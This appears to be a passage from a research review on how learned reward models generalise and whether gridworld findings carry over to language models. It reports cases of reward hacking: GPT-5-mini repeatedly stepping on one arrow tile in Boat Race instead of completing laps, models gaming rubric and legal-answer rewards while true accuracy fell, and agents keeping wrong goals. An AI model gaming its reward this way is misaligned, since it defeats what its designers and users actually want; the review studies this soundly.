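Le and colleagues also tried to preserve what the student had learned before it saw any preferences. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from that of the original pretrained model. This raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. Across all transfers, the average loss from the teacher's labels fell from 1.15 points to 0.23. These results fit the argument that pretrained concepts help a reward to generalise, and that narrow training can damage them. But ANCHOR made a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 less accurate on Anthropic Helpful, where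 it scored 56.8% with the method and 59.4% without it.

The study doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused the losses. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 162 for Anthropic Helpful. The answers also come from different sources, and different judges rated them by different methods. The researchers acknowledge that all these factors changed together. In a gridworld, the tester could have changed them one at a time.

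Some language-model studies test different kinds of shift separately. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests reward models trained on general chat. One set of tests paraphrases the answers or translates them into French or Spanish, which changes the wording but keeps the content. Another uses mathematics and code. Comparing the results can show whether a reward model depends on particular words or lacks knowledge of a subject.

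A drop in a benchmark score can also be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built largely from unpublished prompts that people had written to chatbots, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. But on most of the new test, models have to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. If its errors were independent, a reward model that prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would pick it from four only about 73% of the time, so the format alone could account for much of the drop.

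### When a language model optimises the reward

These accuracy tests have the same weakness as those in the relearning experiments, where Tien and colleagues found rewards that scored over 90% accuracy and still trained poor agents. Le and colleagues also used some of their reward models to pick the best of four answers, and ANCHOR improved the choice by about 2 points over the simplest method. But picking from four answers is weak optimisation, and Le and colleagues did not train a language model on any of the rewards.

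*AI Finds A Way* recounts a well-known early case of stronger optimisation, in which a GPT model trained to maximise a measure of positive sentiment steered its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. Recent reward models can have similar quirks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained language models on medical questions, using rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and tested them on a different set. At first, both the rubric score and a score used as a stand-in for true quality rose. The quality score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the quality score fell 22 points from its peak.

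The true score doesn't always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to answer legal questions wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its reward rose, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell early in training, dropping from 50% to 33% on a smaller test between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the model's KL divergence from its starting point was still small.

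Optimising a learned reward can also work well. Wang and colleagues took their reward model, trained on forum data, and used it as the starting point for the reward in their company's own training. The resulting language models improved by 4% to 8% on internal tests.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on their benchmark predicted fairly well how useful it would be for picking the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, however, results depended on the combination of reward and policy, and could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different base models. The highest-scoring reward model was therefore not always the best choice. Similarly, a gridworld tester who trains only one type of new agent could miss that a learned reward works poorly with other types.

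### Language models in gridworlds

A language model tested in a gridworld has pretrained knowledge that ordinary gridworld agents lack, and the true reward is still known exactly. In Boat Race, one of the grids that Çağatan and Zhao converted to text, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini instead kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued.

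The researchers then told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its task was to complete laps. Its score on the hidden measure rose from −9.06 to 21.96, where the maximum is about 50. Stating the goal in words helped a lot but did not solve the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, scored 48.42 without being told the goal. It could apparently work out what the designer wanted from the structure of the grid, which no agent with random parameters could have done.

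Training on the flawed reward did not bring other models closer to the designer's goal. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 on the visible reward and ended near 0 on the hidden one. The models' prior skill contributed to this result, because they found the easy points at once and never tried a full lap.

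In lava world, the visible reward matches what the designer wants. All four large models did badly there without training, averaging between −6.5 and −54.7. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap in the lava, which is a failure of skill rather than a wrong goal. After reinforcement learning in the same environment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models succeeded at every size.

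Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a choice between two equally short routes to its goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, although its instructions were to reach the goal. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. An agent that had never read about keys would have had no reason to prefer either route.

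These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, some of them small. More capable models may well make fewer such mistakes, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. The results do show that a model can fail even when it has been told the goal and has the right concepts.

There is less evidence about wrong goals in longer tasks. *Technical Report* (2025) studied language-model agents that managed simulated investments and had their goal switched, for example between making profits and reducing emissions. When the switch alone led an agent to state the wrong goal, the agent almost always named a mixture of the two goals. Similarly, Brown and Young found that agents in the 8 × 8 mazes kept some preference for the first goal they had trained on. But training changed the maze agents' parameters, whereas the investment agents received both goals during a single task,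 so the two results may have nothing else in common.

There is also little evidence that current methods would catch a wrong goal in a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, discusses reward models that check each step of a model's reasoning. These checks can find errors in mathematics, where each step is right or wrong by itself. But an agent with a wrong goal may take many steps that each look reasonable, and according to the review, the evidence doesn't show that such checks would detect the wrong goal.

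### Questions to ask about an extrapolation

**Has anyone shown the same mechanism in both the gridworld and the larger system?** Similar outcomes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as the comparison between mazes and investment agents illustrates. A better test is to make the equivalent change in both systems and see whether it has the same effect. For the reward model that favored apologetic answers, adding comparisons in which the apologetic answer is clearly worse would be equivalent to moving the tile in the corner grid. The same explanation would gain support if the preference then disappeared, but something else would be involved if it remained.

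How well a gridworld result applies to a larger system depends partly on whether the researchers specified the shift. "Out of distribution" can mean a new wording, a new subject, a new group of judges, or all three. A gridworld result about moving the goal is weak evidence about a language model whose users have changed their minds. Le and colleagues measured a loss that developers could plausibly encounter in practice, but their results can't confirm a gridworld explanation that depends on one particular change.

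If the claim is about what an agent will do, researchers should test the learned reward by optimising it, because accuracy on fixed comparisons is not enough. The test should use about as much optimisation as the real system will. *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run would have looked like a success if the researchers had stopped at step 240, and like a failure at step 600.
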